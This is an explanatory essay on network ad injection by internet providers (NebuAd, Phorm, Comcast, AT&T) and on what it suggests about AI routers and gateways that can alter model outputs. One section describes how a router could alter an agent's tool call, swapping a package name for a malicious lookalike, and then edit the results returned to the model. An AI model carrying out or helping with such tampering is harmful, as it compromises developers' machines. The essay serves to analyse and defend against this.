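# Lessons from network ad injection for AI intermediaries that alter outputs

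## How intermediaries can change web pages and AI answers

Network ad injection means inserting advertisements, scripts or tracking codes into web traffic as it crosses an internet provider's network. Internet providers and their advertising partners did this between about 2006 and 2016, mostly to earn money from pages that other people had published. Regulators acted in a few cases, but the spread of HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, ended most of the practice.

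Companies have since taken a similar position between AI models and the people or software that use them. They resell access to models, choose which model answers, or build products on top of one. Such a company is an *intermediary*, a party between the source of a message and its recipient that can read or change the message. *Injection* is one kind of change, in which the intermediary adds content that neither the source nor the recipient put there. How far the experience with internet providers applies to these companies depends partly on what an intermediary can access in each setting and why.

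### The path of a web page

Suppose a browser requests a page from a small newspaper's site over HTTP, the web's transfer protocol, without encryption. The browser sends one line with the name of the page, then several headers, which are lines of technical information such as the reader's preferred language. The server sends back its own headers and then the page, written in HTML, the web's markup language. One of the server's headers gives the length of the content. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard for the protocol, includes a sample exchange of this kind, all of it in readable text.

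On its way to the reader, the page travels in packets through equipment that belongs to several companies. The last company is usually the reader's internet provider, which carries everything the reader sends and receives. Its machines can pick out unencrypted web traffic by its port number (80 by default), reassemble the packets and read the page. A machine can then change the page by adding, for example, a line that loads a script from an advertising company's server, correcting the length header to match, and sending the result on. The browser runs the script as if the newspaper had written it, because HTTP gives the browser no way to check. The newspaper doesn't find out either, because its server sent the right page and its logs show only what the server sent.

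Fielding and his co-editors distinguish a proxy, which the user's side chooses, from equipment lower in the network that filters or redirects traffic without the senders' knowledge or permission. They write that the second kind is "indistinguishable (at a protocol level) from an on-path attacker". An internet provider that inserts an advertisement and a criminal who inserts malicious code alter the message in the same way. Any difference between them lies in their contracts and motives, which the browser cannot inspect.

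### What HTTPS guarantees, and how far

HTTPS carries the same messages inside a connection that uses Transport Layer Security, or TLS. Rescorla's 2026 edition of the standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, lists three properties of such a connection. The browser can verify which server it has reached. Only the two end points can see the data, although an observer can still see roughly how much there is. Nobody can change the data on the way without detection. These properties should hold even against an attacker who completely controls the network, and an internet provider has nearly that much control over its own customers' connections.

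The connection begins with a handshake, in which the browser and server exchange values that let both compute the same secret keys. Someone who only watches the exchange cannot compute them. The server also sends a certificate, which ties the site's name to a public key, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. An internet provider can copy the certificate, which is public, but cannot produce the signature without the private key. After the handshake, the browser and server split their traffic into records and protect each one with the shared keys. If a machine in between alters even one byte, the record fails its check and the browser rejects it. The internet provider can still block the page or slow it down, but it can no longer insert its line of script.

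All of this applies to one connection. Rescorla defines an end point as the client or the server of a connection, so a message that crosses several connections has a new pair of end points for each. Fielding and his co-editors draw a chain with three intermediaries between browser and server, which makes four connections, all of which may use TLS. An intermediary that *terminates* a connection ends one encrypted connection and opens another, and it holds the message in readable form in between. A tunnel passes the encrypted bytes along unread. Many website owners want a terminating intermediary, for instance to store copies of pages and deliver them faster. But Reis, Gribble and colleagues pointed out in 2008, in *Detecting In-Flight Page Changes with Web Tripwires*, that a proxy acting as an HTTPS end point can alter pages without the server receiving any sign of the change.

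### The path of an AI request

For AI services, termination in the middle is routine. Take a developer who works with a coding agent, a program that sends requests to a language model and carries out the actions the model selects. If the agent connects straight to the *provider*, the company that runs the model and answers requests to it, one TLS connection covers the whole distance. The developer can instead change a single setting, the address to which the agent sends its requests, and enter the address of an *API router*. This is a service that takes requests for AI models at one address and forwards them to one of several providers. (An API is the interface through which one program uses another company's service.)

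In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the router then checks the developer's credential, selects one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, passes the answer back as it arrives and records the usage for billing. The agent's TLS connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. During the request, the router therefore holds the prompt, the answer and whatever the agent's tools have returned in plain text. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this doesn't break any encryption, because the user pointed the software at the router and the router is a legitimate end point of both connections. Router companies are open about this. OpenRouter, which runs a large router, calls itself a proxy in its *Frequently Asked Questions* and promises European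 customers that requests to its EU address are "decrypted in the EU".

People accept this arrangement for ordinary reasons. A router offers many models on one bill and switches to another provider when the first one fails. Some routers charge less than the provider or get around its regional restrictions. Employers also run their own intermediaries. Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, describes a gateway that an organisation places between its developers and the provider to set budgets, keep audit logs and avoid handing out the provider's credential. Most agents allow for an intermediary. Among the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, Luo and colleagues counted 25 agents and chat programs for which a custom address made sense, and 23 of them accepted either a custom address or the user's own credentials.

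Once the developer has switched to a gateway that uses Anthropic's message format, Claude Code treats the gateway as if it were Anthropic's own service and cannot tell which provider is behind it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide*.

A router's basic job is to pass on what it receives. A *wrapper* is a product that one company builds on another company's model, with its own instructions, interface and filters. By design, the wrapper's maker writes part of every request and decides how much of the answer the customer sees. A *platform* is a service through which people use AI, and it controls what appears on their screens or what happens to the output. One company can have several of these roles. For example, a provider with its own chat application is also a platform. The customer's connection to a wrapper or platform normally uses HTTPS too, but HTTPS guarantees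 only that the answer arrived as the wrapper or platform sent it.

### Sentences and commands

A model's answer can contain text for a person to read and *tool calls*, which are structured instructions that software outside the model carries out, such as to run a command or send a payment. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual sequence as a loop. The developer's program gives the model a list of available tools, the model outputs a request to use one, the program executes the request and returns the result, and the model continues from there.

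Suppose the developer asks the model to fix a failing build. The model returns a sentence explaining that the project lacks a package called lodash, and a tool call. The call has the three fields listed in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*: an identifier, the name of the tool (here `run`) and an input (here `npm install lodash`, which downloads the package).

A router could change the sentence so that it recommends a paid product instead, but nothing happens until a person decides to act on it. If the router leaves the sentence alone and instead changes one letter of the package name in the command, so that it matches a malicious package published under the lookalike name, the agent reads the field and runs the command. As Xie and colleagues note, a coding agent's command runs with the developer's own authority on the machine. An agent that asks for approval first would show the altered command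 beside the unaltered sentence, which seems to explain it, and the developer could easily overlook one wrong letter. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found that 9 of 428 routers injected malicious code.

The command's result returns to the model through the same router, so the router can also edit the evidence that might have helped the model detect the wrong package.

Like an altered command in an AI's output, a script injected into a web page takes actions and does not merely persuade the reader. But browsers largely confine a script to the page that contains it, while a command run on a developer's machine can reach files, passwords and other programs. Altered plain text can also do harm in AI systems. Some programs search a model's prose for a decision and then act on it, so changing a sentence there works much like changing a command.

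### Four kinds of change

An intermediary that can read a message can add to it, remove from it, rewrite it or replace it. Ad injection adds material to a web page. Reis and colleagues, for example, found advertisements and scripts from internet providers' partners in a test page they had published. An AI intermediary can add to the request as well as to the answer. OpenRouter is phasing out an option that adds web search results to the user's prompt before the model receives it.

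Removals are harder to notice than additions because they leave nothing to see. Some mobile carriers in the same 2008 study stripped blank space from pages to save bandwidth, and some companies' proxies deleted tags the researchers had included to ask that their page not be stored. OpenRouter's *Message Transforms* describes an AI counterpart. When a prompt is too long for the chosen model, the router deletes or shortens messages from the middle of the conversation until the rest fits. It does this by default for models that can take in no more than 8,192 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If customers switch this off, an overlong request fails with an error message, so they at least learn that the prompt was too long.

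Rewriting alters what is already there, as in the command with the changed letter. It can also be a service. OpenRouter's optional *Response Healing* feature repairs answers that should be in JSON, a strict data format, by adding a missing bracket or deleting a stray comma. It also discards any sentences the model wrote around the data, so it removes text as well as rewriting it.

In substitution, the intermediary replaces the requested page or answer with a different one. Public Wi-Fi networks do this when they show a sign-in page instead of the site the visitor requested. With AI, the usual form is *model substitution*, which means answering with a different or degraded model in place of the one the customer requested or the seller advertised. OpenRouter, for example, lets customers list several models in order of preference. If the first returns an error or refuses on moderation grounds,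 the next one answers, and the reply names the model that was used. The customer arranged this substitution and can see it. However, the model's name also passes through the router, so a dishonest router could insert the name the customer expected.

### Four questions for every case

OpenRouter publishes descriptions of all these features. If another company made the same changes in secret, its customers would have good reason to object, so the kind of change alone does not determine whether anyone has a valid complaint. Cases also differ in who made the change, who had agreed to it, who could notice it, and what stopped it.

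The people at each end of a message may want different things, so one may agree to a change and the other may not. A reader who installs an ad blocker has agreed to remove advertisements, but the newspaper that depends on them for income has not. AI requests can involve more parties, such as an employer who sets up a gateway and a developer who has to use it. The scope of the agreement matters too. Luo and colleagues argue that people who use a router permit it to read their traffic but never authorise it to alter the commands their agents run. That seems right as a default, though a customer who turns on JSON repair has permitted that one alteration. It would be odd to infer that the customer permitted any other.

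Alterations are hard to notice because the recipient normally sees only the altered message and the source knows only what it sent. With a newspaper, someone could compare the delivered copy against a fixed page. A model generates each answer anew, and two unaltered answers to the same question may differ in wording, so the customer has no original to compare with the answer. Xie and colleagues observe that, from outside, a router's substitute looks no different from the provider's exact response.

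The last question matters most when comparing the two periods. TLS prevents an internet provider from changing a page if the provider is not an end point of the connection, but it cannot prevent an AI router that is an end point from changing an answer. Where encryption cannot help, the changes may continue, or they may end because a regulator intervenes, customers find out and leave, or the AI provider starts to sign its answers so that the user's software can check them.

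## NebuAd and Phorm: advertising firms inside internet providers' networks

Between 2006 and 2008, two advertising companies placed equipment inside internet providers' networks to monitor customers' web browsing. NebuAd worked with regional internet providers in the United States, and Phorm worked with BT, Britain's national telephone company. Both sold behavioural advertising, which chooses advertisements based on what a person has looked at over time. Someone who has visited several travel sites might later see an airline's advertisement on an unrelated news page.

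Advertising networks already tracked people's browsing with the cooperation of websites. Leslie Harris, president of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, told a Senate committee in *Privacy Implications of Online Advertising* (2008) that a network normally learns about a visit only if the site belongs to the network. An internet provider carries all of a customer's traffic, she explained, so a network that made a deal with one could record every page the customer opened. The network bought advertising space on ordinary websites, filled it according to the customers' profiles and shared the income with the internet provider. Financial analysts expected BT to earn an extra £85 million a year, according to The Register's *BT and Phorm secretly tracked 18,000 customers in 2006* (2008).

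NebuAd and Phorm both altered web traffic partly to plant cookies. A cookie is a short text that a website stores in the browser, which the browser sends back on later visits to the same site. The companies could read traffic without changing it, but a profile is useful only if the network can recognise the customer's browser when there is an advertisement to show, and the network needs a cookie to do that.

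### The sixth packet in Google's page

On March 10, 2008, a customer of the internet provider WOW! complained in an online forum that his connection was forcing cookies onto his machine when he visited google.com. Other customers saw the same thing, and by the next day they knew WOW! was using NebuAd. Two advocacy groups, Free Press and Public Knowledge, had the software tester Robert Topolski investigate. He had earlier shown that Comcast, a large cable company, was interfering with its customers' file sharing.

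Topolski (2008), in *NebuAd and Partner ISPs*, tested a WOW! subscriber's connection. On a freshly installed copy of Windows, he repeatedly opened and closed a browser with google.com as its home page and recorded every packet that arrived. About one time in ten, the browser picked up cookies from a.faireagle.com and several other advertising domains. This never happened on his own connection, which came from a different company.

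The recorded packets showed how the cookies got there. Google's page and its headers totaled less than 6,900 bytes, which would fit in five packets of up to 1,430 bytes each, but six arrived. The sixth contained only a 134-byte script, which the browser placed after the tag that ends Google's page. The packet listed the address and port of Google's server as its source. It also had the correct sequence number, which computers use to put packets in order and reject strays, so the browser accepted it as the end of Google's response.

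The script made the browser fetch more code from a.faireagle.com. Fair Eagle described itself on its website as a NebuAd subsidiary. That code loaded the tracking cookies, which could later identify the customer wherever NebuAd had bought advertising space. NebuAd derived an identifying code from the internet provider's customer record, so a customer who deleted the cookies would get the same identity back. Topolski found the same pattern at yahoo.com. Google employees confirmed that the script was not in the page their servers sent.

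Topolski tested only one subscriber's line at one internet provider, and the groups that employed him were campaigning against such practices. But the 2007 measurement by Reis and colleagues had also detected NebuAd, and NebuAd's reply did not refute his main finding. The company's statement, reported in Next TV's *NebuAd Responds To Critical Report*, called Topolski's account inaccurate and denied modifying any publisher's code. It acknowledged using code to place cookies but said this code was "clearly demarcated outside of" the publisher's own. That is true in a narrow sense, because the script came after Google's closing tag, but the browser still ran it with the same permissions as Google's own scripts.

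NebuAd defended its privacy practices by saying that its cookies held no specific information about a user, that other advertising networks also placed cookies, that it required internet providers to give customers "robust notice", and that customers could opt out. Its chief executive, Robert Dykes, said the company collected no names or addresses and was "setting the gold standard" for privacy in online advertising, according to MediaPost's *NebuAd, Privacy Advocates Face Off Before Senate Today*. The comparison with other networks omits that they place cookies through websites that have agreed to carry their code, whereas Google had made no such agreement with NebuAd.

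### BT's undisclosed trials

Phorm was called 121Media until 2007. From September 23 to October 6, 2006, BT ran Phorm's system, then named PageSense, on the connections of about 18,000 customers. The system inserted JavaScript into every page they opened. It sorted people by interests such as finance, weight loss and job hunting, and showed them advertisements for a credit card, Weight Watchers or the jobs site Monster on websites where Phorm had bought space. BT wrote in an internal report, which The Register obtained, that the customers "were not made aware of this fact" because one aim was not to affect their experience.

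WikiLeaks published the 52-page report in June 2008. According to a summary forwarded in Weinstein (2008), *Internal BT report apparently reveals Phorm-related violations*, there were 18,875,324 acts of interception and modification, and an estimated 7,000 customers received a cookie. The summary also accuses the companies of hijacking charity advertisements, but the quoted passage supports a milder reading. Phorm had paid for the advertising space, and its advertisements replaced a "default" advertisement for a charity such as Oxfam whenever the system found a match. The charity advertisements may therefore have been placeholders that Phorm had put there.

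During the first trial, fragments of the inserted JavaScript appeared in posts on web forums and puzzled readers. BT's engineers concluded that the scripts made people more likely to realise that someone was profiling them, and the later version of the system did not use scripts.

BT ran a second secret trial in the summer of 2007. One customer, worried that someone was monitoring his business's financial data, looked up an unfamiliar address that his computer kept contacting. An employee of 121Media had registered it. BT denied any involvement and at one point blamed malware, according to ISPreview, a British broadband news site. In February 2008, BT, Virgin Media and Carphone Warehouse announced plans to use Phorm openly. Journalists then returned to the customer's story, and in April BT admitted to both trials.

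BT never gave a number for the second trial. Phorm said the trial involved "tens of thousands" of users for a couple of days at its peak. The Register's *BT's 'illegal' 2007 Phorm trial profiled tens of thousands* (2008) put the total for both trials at between 38,000 and 108,000 customers. BT said it could not identify the customers involved, so it could not inform them afterwards.

### How Phorm planted its cookies

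Phorm explained the system it now wanted to launch, called Webwise, to Richard Clayton, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, and let him publish the details. His account, Clayton (2008), *The Phorm "Webwise" System*, uses a customer's first visit to cnn.com as its example:

1. The browser requests the CNN page. Equipment in the internet provider's network finds no Phorm cookie in the request and diverts it to a machine that poses as CNN. That machine redirects the browser to webwise.net.
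2. The browser goes to webwise.net, where another diverted connection reads the customer's identifying number from a cookie or issues a new random one. It sends the browser to a special address at cnn.com.
3. The machine poses as CNN again, stores a cookie containing the number under CNN's name, and redirects the browser to the page it first wanted.
4. The browser repeats its original request, now with the cookie. The equipment removes the cookie and lets the request through to the real CNN.

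Phorm needed this detour because a browser returns a cookie only to the site that set it. To recognise a customer on every site, Phorm had to plant a cookie under every site's name. CNN would normally not find out, but the cookie would reach its servers if the customer visited CNN within three days through another internet provider or over HTTPS.

Once a browser had the cookie, the equipment copied the pages the browser received. A machine at the internet provider picked out search terms and the ten most frequent words, leaving out numbers and email addresses. A second machine matched these terms and words to advertising categories such as travel. Phorm then discarded the words and the page address and kept the category, the date and the random number for at most six months. The system ignored encrypted traffic. It showed advertisements only on websites that had joined Phorm's network. Contrary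 to early speculation, it did not insert them into other sites' pages.

Webwise forged redirects before a page loaded but did not change the page's text. Clayton acknowledged that Phorm had some justification for claiming that it could not identify individuals and that it more than met the data protection rules. He still believed that the system broke the law on interception, and The Register (2008) quoted his objection that Phorm was mixing up data protection and privacy. A company that deletes data within seconds may still have read it without permission. In his Light Blue Touchpaper post, *The Phorm "Webwise" System* (2008), he also objected to the company's assumption that it had "the right to impersonate trusted websites".

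### NebuAd loses its partners

On May 16, 2008, US Representatives Edward Markey and Joe Barton wrote to the chief executive of Charter, a large cable company that had announced a trial with NebuAd. They asked Charter to delay the plan until they had looked into it. Charter had intended to start on June 15 but postponed, according to Free Press (2008). MediaPost's *NebuAd Accused Of Ignoring Online Privacy Basic Rules* reported that Charter gave technological issues as the reason.

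The Senate Commerce Committee questioned Dykes at a hearing on July 9. On August 1, House members wrote to 33 internet and software companies asking whether they inspected customers' traffic and what they told customers about it. By late September, all of NebuAd's partners had suspended their tests, Dykes had announced his departure, and the company had given up behavioural advertising. Gigi Sohn, president of Public Knowledge, credited Congress with the partners' withdrawal. But no agency had taken enforcement action, as Sohn (2008) told the Senate in *Broadband Providers and Consumer Privacy*. Every internet provider that replied to the House members had concluded that what it did was lawful.

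CDT disagreed. The federal wiretap law, which the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 extended to internet traffic, forbids anyone to intercept the contents of a communication in transit, with some exceptions. It defines interception as acquiring the contents with a device, and contents as anything about the substance or meaning of the message. In *Privacy Law and Online Advertising*, Kathleen Ann Ruane (2009), a lawyer at Congress's research service, concluded that recording which pages people requested and what they searched for probably met both definitions. An internet provider may intercept traffic when necessary to run its service, but she doubted that selling advertising qualified. A separate rule forbids internet providers to disclose contents to outsiders.

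That left consent, which federal law requires from only one party, and that party can be the website. A court had earlier cleared the advertising company DoubleClick because the websites where it tracked people had agreed to the tracking in their contracts. NebuAd monitored visits to sites it had no contract with, so for those it needed the customer's consent. CDT argued in *ISP, Ad Networking Scheme May Violate Federal and State Wiretap Laws* that this consent had to be express and given before the copying began. It added that twelve states required the consent of every party to certain communications. In those states, the websites would have to agree too, according to InternetNews' *CDT Charges ISP Ad Scheme Might Be Illegal*. Dykes called CDT's analysis "grievously wrong".

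The lawsuits that followed did little to settle the dispute. Kathleen and Terry Kirch, customers of the internet provider Embarq in Gardner, Kansas, sued for unlawful interception. Embarq had routed all traffic there through NebuAd's equipment from December 2007 to March 2008. In 2011 a district court ruled for Embarq, finding that the company itself had intercepted nothing and that the Kirches had in any case consented by accepting its privacy policy.

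The appeals court upheld the result but relied only on the first ground. In Hartz (2012), *Kirch v. Embarq Management Co*, the court noted that the law had once let people sue anyone who procured an interception, but that Congress had removed those words in 1986. Customers could therefore sue only the company that did the intercepting. Embarq had seen no more of its customers' traffic than any internet provider sees in the ordinary course of business, and the law exempts that access. The court did not decide whether NebuAd had intercepted anything or whether a privacy policy could count as consent. The Kirches' separate suit against NebuAd ended in a settlement.

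Sohn, citing CDT's analysis, warned in 2008 that some of these rules might not apply to an internet provider that inspected traffic itself. After the *Kirch* ruling, a provider that left the inspection to a partner was also fairly safe from a customer's interception claim. The partner could still be sued, but by then NebuAd had abandoned the business.

### No prosecution in Britain, but a new law

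British law makes it a crime to intercept communications intentionally without lawful authority, and prosecutors must approve any case. In April 2011 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) refused a private individual's request to prosecute BT and Phorm. It said that the available evidence was insufficient for a realistic prospect of conviction and that a prosecution would not serve the public interest. SCL's *BT and Phorm* (2011) lists the CPS's reasons. The companies' lawyers, and informally the Home Office, had advised that the system was probably lawful. BT received contrary advice after its second covert trial and then stopped the trials. The data was anonymised and later destroyed, nobody had shown any loss, and a court would probably impose only a nominal penalty.

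The prosecutors inferred that any offence was probably an honest mistake. BT's report weakens that inference a little. Months before the second trial, its engineers called the first a "stealth trial" and wrote that BT should check the proposed cookie-based opt-out "once the legal position is clearer". This shows that BT knew some of the legal questions were open before it ran a trial on tens of thousands more people without telling them. It doesn't prove that BT knew it was breaking the law, because the passage about the legal position concerned cookies, not interception.

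The European Commission took up the case from a different side. Complaints from British internet users led it to ask how the UK had put EU privacy rules into law, and by January 2009 it had sent three letters without receiving a satisfactory answer, according to EDRi's *UK Government ignores the European Commission regarding Phorm* (2009). In April 2009 it opened proceedings against the UK itself. The Register's *UK gets final warning over Phorm trials* sets out the three faults the Commission had identified by October:

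- The UK had no independent authority to hear complaints about interception by companies.
- British law allowed interception by anyone with "reasonable grounds for believing" that the people concerned had consented. The EU rules required consent that was freely given, specific and informed.
- British law punished only intentional interception.

In September 2010 the European Commission decided to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, and the UK government changed the law the following year. Jackson, in *UK—No prosecution for BT and Phorm*, explains that the amendment removed the defence of reasonable belief that both parties had consented. It also let the Interception of Communications Commissioner fine companies for unlawful interception, even if unintentional. According to the European Commission's *Digital Agenda* (2012), the Commission closed its case in January 2012, satisfied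 that UK law now required explicit consent.

The schedule *Monetary penalty notices* capped the fine at £50,000, an amount analysts had expected BT to earn from Phorm in about five hours. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which later replaced these rules, kept the same limit. The change to the consent rule probably mattered more, because companies could no longer defend themselves by arguing that they believed their customers had agreed. These changes did not drive Phorm out of Britain, as BT had dropped the system in 2009, two years before the law changed, after public anger made it a liability.

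### Whether a privacy policy or an opt-out counts as consent

The companies had a reasonable argument that users had consented. People accept an internet provider's terms when they sign up, and contracts generally bind those who don't read them. A Home Office official had advised that Phorm's system would probably be legal if users gave explicit consent or accepted their provider's terms. The Kansas district court took a similar view of Embarq's privacy policy. Most online advertising was also opt-out, so companies tracked people until they objected.

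WOW!'s terms weaken the argument. Without alerting customers, the company added a sentence saying it might use an advertising network to help present advertisements "on our Web site", but NebuAd was monitoring visits to other companies' sites. A separate help page, which customers would have had to find themselves, said that the network observed anonymous activity across the internet.

CenturyTel, another of NebuAd's partners, emailed customers a link to its updated privacy policy. The policy was more informative than most, disclosing that a partner delivered advertisements based on "anonymous surfing behavior" and that this might involve "ad tags outside the publisher's existing HTML code". An engineer might have recognised this as injection, but few other readers could have. The policy did not mention that CenturyTel was handing over customers' traffic. A later letter presented the service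 as advertising "for your convenience and benefit".

Ruane discusses an earlier case in which drug companies let an advertising firm, Pharmatrak, record visits to their websites, provided that it collected no personal information. It collected some anyway, perhaps by accident. The court held that the party giving consent sets its limits, and that the drug companies had not consented to the collection of personal data. By the same reasoning, customers who accepted advertising based on anonymous browsing had not agreed to let an outside firm copy all their traffic or insert a script into Google's page.

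Sohn told the Senate that customers who opted out of NebuAd stopped seeing targeted advertisements and no longer had a stored profile, but their internet provider kept sending their traffic through NebuAd's equipment. The opt-out therefore did not stop the reading of their traffic, which was the part that needed consent. BT's secret trials offered no opt-out. The one BT planned for the full launch relied on a cookie, which people who cared about their privacy were the most likely to clear. According to the leaked report's summary, customers would be opted back in whenever they cleared their cookies or changed computers.

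A short, plain notice and a choice before any copying began would have met most of these objections on the customer's side. NebuAd's partners did not try this, probably because fewer customers would have taken part. Phorm told Clayton that it preferred an opt-out because more people would end up using the system, effectively admitting that many customers would not have agreed if BT had asked them first. BT did invite customers to take part in its third trial, in late 2008.

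Even willing customers could not have agreed on behalf of the websites. The law blog Laboratorium pointed out in *Packet Injection as Infringement* that US copyright law protects internet providers that merely transmit material, if they do not modify it. A provider that changed a page risked losing that protection, and the website could argue that it had only permitted delivery of the page as sent.

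Phorm assumed that a site open to search engines was openly published and that it could therefore analyse visits to the site. Site owners could opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages not to access. But Phorm had not mentioned this in its documentation before Clayton asked, and at the meeting it could not tell him what name its system looked for in the file. Without that name, a newspaper could not write a rule that blocked Phorm but still allowed Google.

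## Altered web pages: a 2007 measurement and the Comcast and AT&T hotspots

Topolski's packet capture showed what NebuAd did to one customer's pages. The summer before, Reis and colleagues had tried to measure how often pages in general changed on the way to readers. They published a test page that compared the HTML each browser received with the HTML their server had sent.

### How the web tripwire worked

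The researchers made the comparison with a short script, which they called a web tripwire. It brought the original and the delivered copy together in the browser:

1. The server sent a small starter page. It contained the tripwire and a copy of the test page, encoded so that equipment on the way was unlikely to alter it.
2. The tripwire requested the test page itself. This looked like any other page request, so equipment that changed pages would change this one too.
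3. The tripwire compared the page that arrived with the encoded copy. If they differed, it reported the difference to the server and showed the visitor a message.

The researchers filled the page with ordinary-looking text, links and tags to make it a realistic target. Early reports suggested that NebuAd altered only sites with addresses ending in .com, so the researchers loaded identical copies from several kinds of address. They later added two new addresses in case someone had started to skip the first ones. Most of the equipment and software they detected altered every copy, although some of NebuAd's insertions appeared only on .com pages.

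A tripwire needs a known original, which is a problem for sites that generate each page on request. Reis and colleagues suggested that such sites store a copy of what they send, or test a separate fixed page in the background. Outside checks on AI services have the same problem, which is one reason they rely on statistics.

### Most changes came from the readers' own software

The test page went online on July 24, 2007, and reached the front pages of two technology news sites, Slashdot and Digg, the next day. Over 20 days, browsers at 50,171 internet addresses loaded it. At 657 of those addresses, or 1.3%, at least one copy of the page had changed on the way.

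Internet providers were responsible for a small share of the changes. About 70% came from software on the visitors' computers, mostly pop-up blockers and ad blockers, which worked by adding a script to every page. One firewall program, ZoneAlarm, accounted for 210 addresses. Another 107 addresses received a blank page, apparently because of a fault in transit.

At 46 addresses, or about one in 1,100, the internet provider seemed to have changed the page on purpose. The study's categories suggest that about 30 of these cases involved compression to save bandwidth. The other 16 involved advertising code. Six of the 16 addresses belonged to customers of MetroFi, which ran free wireless networks and put advertisements on every page. Five received code from NebuAd's servers, though one of the five was NebuAd's own address.

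Injected advertising therefore reached about one address in 3,100. The measurement predates some of NebuAd's trials (Embarq's started that December). It also sampled readers of Slashdot and Digg, who were probably more likely than most people to install ad blockers and firewalls, so the 70% share may be too high for the general public. It is harder to guess whether they also used different internet providers.

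The overall count is a lower bound. The test page had no advertisements, so an ad blocker that only deleted them would not have changed it, and the tripwire did not check images. An intermediary could also have left the test page alone, removed the tripwire, or replaced the whole page including the script. Reis and colleagues thought that few intermediaries would have bothered to do this during a short study. For permanent use, they proposed disguising the script and varying it often, but they did not say who would win the resulting arms race.

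The University of Washington's *In-Flight Web Page Modifications* nevertheless recommended tripwires to websites that found HTTPS too expensive. In its tests, a tripwire reduced the number of visits a server could handle by 4%, while HTTPS reduced it by more than 90%. A tripwire also informed the website of alterations, whereas HTTPS lets the browser reject an altered page without telling the server. The tool was free, and a site could add one version of it with a single line of code.

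### Damage that nobody intended

Some of the worst effects came from software that people had installed to protect themselves. A firewall from the company CA added pop-up-blocking code to every page, including the box where people typed comments on some sites, so the code became part of the comment. Reis and colleagues found `_popupControl()` in 28 MySpace blogs and comments and on more than 20 web forums. Fragments of Phorm's scripts had similarly turned up in forum posts during BT's first trial.

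Other scripts worked alone but failed in combination. The CA firewall's script and a compression script used by several internet providers sometimes crashed the tripwire in Internet Explorer, so it could not report the change. The researchers learned of the crashes only because visitors wrote to them. The makers of such scripts could not have tested them against every page on the web.

At 125 addresses, the altering software left the page open to *cross-site scripting*, an attack that places code in another site's page, where the browser runs it with that site's permissions. Nearly all of these visitors used the ad blockers Ad Muncher or Proxomitron. Ad Muncher and two popular filter sets for Proxomitron copied each page's URL into a comment in the page's code without checking the URL for characters that could end the comment.

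An attacker could exploit this by adding script to the end of the address in a link to a bank's home page. The bank's server would ignore the extra text and return its normal page. The ad blocker would then copy the full address into a comment in the page, the added text would end the comment early, and the browser would run the rest as the bank's own code. Reis and colleagues tried this on a replica of a large bank's page and made the login form send the account name and password to an attacker's server.

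The bank had made no mistake and could not have fixed the flaw, which was in the page-altering software. Such a flaw endangered almost every unencrypted page the software's users opened, whereas a similar flaw in a website usually endangers only that site. The makers of both products released fixes after the researchers alerted them.

### A red banner on Comcast's hotspots

In 2014 Ryan Singel, co-founder of the startup Contextly, was in a café reading the news site Mediagazer over one of Comcast's public Wi-Fi hotspots. Several times, a small red advertisement with the words "XFINITY WiFi Peppy" slid across the bottom of the page and disappeared. Singel learned that Mediagazer had not placed it. According to Gizmodo's *Comcast Is Injecting Ads Right Into Web Pages At Its Public Hotspots*, he took screenshots, captured some of the code, and concluded that Comcast was adding JavaScript to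 the packets that the site's server returned.

Charlie Douglas, a Comcast spokesman, confirmed the practice. He said that the programme had started months earlier and applied only to the public hotspots, of which Comcast claimed 3.5 million, and not to customers' routers at home. The banner appeared about every seven minutes. It identified the network as Comcast's Xfinity service and advertised Xfinity apps to download, as FierceVideo's *Comcast Wi-Fi ads raise security, net neutrality concerns* reported.

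Douglas called the banner a courtesy to people who might not be sure whose hotspot they were using. In TechNewsWorld's *Comcast Ad Tinkering Could Muck Up WiFi Security*, he compared it to a watermark that assured customers they were "truly connected to an Xfinity WiFi hotspot". Customers had reason to want that assurance, because anyone can set up a hotspot with a familiar name. But the operator of a fake hotspot could insert a red banner just as easily, so the banner proved nothing and could have reassured people who were on the wrong network.

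Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that Comcast's code could create security holes in sites that had none. The ad blockers of 2007 had done this. Michael Jude, an industry analyst, thought the added risk was marginal because most pages run JavaScript anyway. He may have been right about this small script, since nobody reported a security hole in it. Still, websites choose and test their own scripts, and they could not test Comcast's.

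### Third-party ads at Dulles Airport

A year later, Jonathan Mayer, a lawyer and computer scientist at Stanford, was using AT&T's free Wi-Fi at Dulles Airport near Washington when he saw advertisements on sites that don't normally carry them. Stanford's home page had one for a fashion retailer in the middle and one for AT&T across the bottom. Advertisements also appeared on the website of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, and the Wall Street Journal's page had extra ones beside its own.

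Mayer opened the source code of the pages. He found three edits to each page that arrived over HTTP, which he listed in Web Policy's *AT&T Hotspots*:

- A stylesheet at the top of the page, which set the layout of the advertisements.
- A backup image for browsers that could not run JavaScript. Its address looked as if it belonged to the website being visited, and the hotspot apparently intercepted requests for it.
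- Two scripts at the end of the page, which controlled the advertisements and loaded them from other companies.

The stylesheet and scripts came from the servers of RaGaPa, a startup that offered to "monetize your network". MediaPost's *AT&T Intercepts WiFi Traffic To Inject Ads* reported that RaGaPa's website also promised hotspot owners "deep analytics on user traffic" for better targeting. The company's product sheet described one set-up that sent all users' traffic through RaGaPa's servers. Mayer read the sheet only after leaving the airport, so he could not test whether AT&T used that set-up.

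The day after Mayer published his findings, AT&T said that it had tried the advertisements "for a limited time" at Dulles and Reagan National, Washington's other main airport, and that the trial was over. The statement, reported in Fierce Network's *AT&T injecting advertising into websites when users connect to its Wi-Fi hotspots*, gave no dates, so it is unclear whether Mayer's post caused AT&T to stop. The addresses of the injected files contained the number 07252015. If that is a date, somebody set up this version a month before the post.

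### Free Wi-Fi as a defence

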